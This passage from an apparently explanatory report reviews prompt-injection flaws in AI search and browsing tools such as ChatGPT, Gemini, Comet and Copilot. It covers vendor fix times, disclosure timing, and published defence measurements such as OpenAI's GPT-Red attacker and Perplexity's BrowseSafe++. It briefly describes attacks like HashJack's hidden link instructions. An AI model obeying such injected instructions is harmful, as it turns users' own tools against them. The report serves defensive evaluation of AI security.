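| ChatGPT links (TRA-2025-22) | April 15 | 15, when it reached all users | 87 | The first fix failed; none recorded for the last |
| Gemini search history (TRA-2025-23) | April 4 | Date of rollback not published | 112, when Google described the fix | None recorded |
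| Comet page summaries | July 25 | 2 | 19, when the flaw appeared to be patched | The first fix failed; the second passed, but later tests found it incomplete |

Gemini users may have been at risk for fewer than 112 days, because Google could have rolled back the model well before it described the fix. The 19-day figure for Comet is too low if only a complete repair counts. Google took 76 days to fix the Cloud Assist flaw and 63 days to fix the browsing tool.

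These figures don't show how quickly vendors usually act, because published cases are a biased sample. Testers are more likely to write about serious flaws and disputes than about small errors that vendors fix the same day. Flaws that vendors find and fix themselves may never become public. Unfixed flaws have no repair time, so leaving them out makes vendors look faster. For example, the manipulation of ChatGPT search results that Tenable reported was still unfixed after 84 days, when Tenable published its report.

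Publication dates also affect the figures. OpenAI described its final link fix the day after Tenable reminded it of the deadline. Google asked Tenable to delay publishing the search history flaw, first by 48 hours and eventually until July 25, the day Google supplied details of the fix. These two intervals may partly reflect how long Tenable was willing to wait.

### What vendors publish about their defences

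A tester can check a single fix, but only the vendor can easily measure how its defences perform across thousands of attacks. In 2026, vendors differ greatly in how much they publish of these measurements.

In his post for Google, Gavish explains where the company's test attacks come from but gives no success rates. Google creates many variations of newly discovered attacks, keeps some of them out of the training data, and tries attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs. The only percentage in the post, 75%, is an increase in Google's production of synthetic attack data and doesn't measure how well the defences work. Outsiders can attack the finished products, but without Google's earlier results they can't check its claim that attacks now succeed less often.

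OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models and then used in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now works less than 10% of the time. On several tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools, which are closer to AI search, GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97%.

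GPT-Red appears to be a strong attacker. In a simulated competition against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. However, GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its low failure rate against GPT-Red may not carry over to an attacker that uses different methods. Testing on scenarios kept out of training helps, but OpenAI still used the same attacker. OpenAI reasonably keeps GPT-Red private to prevent criminals from using it, but this means outsiders can't repeat the test. The results for GPT-5.6 also don't establish how well its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resists attacks.

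Microsoft confirmed that it patched Reprompt, but this does not show how well Copilot resists similar attacks. The same is true of the fixes for HashJack, which hides instructions in part of a link to a trusted page. Belshaw's *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon* quotes The Register as reporting that Microsoft and Perplexity applied fixes, while Google classed the problem as intended behaviour and declined to fix it. Microsoft researchers also helped run the 2025 email competition described by Abdelnabi and colleagues, which published success rates for individual defences. Outsiders can examine those data, but they come from a simulated assistant, not from Copilot.

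Perplexity published *BrowseSafe++* in October 2026. The paper gives error rates for named models, explains how the researchers built the test and includes results unflattering to detectors in general. The company had already released the malicious pages from an earlier version of the collection. Outsiders can use those pages and the published settings to repeat much of this work on the same models. But the researchers ran the tests in a controlled environment and not on Comet itself, so the results don't show whether Perplexity fully fixed its browser, which was Brave's question.

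Vendors could make their figures easier to check without releasing their attack tools. OpenAI, for example, could let an independent laboratory run GPT-Red against the public version of ChatGPT and add its own attacks. The laboratory could then publish the success rates for both sets of attacks and withhold the text of any that still work.
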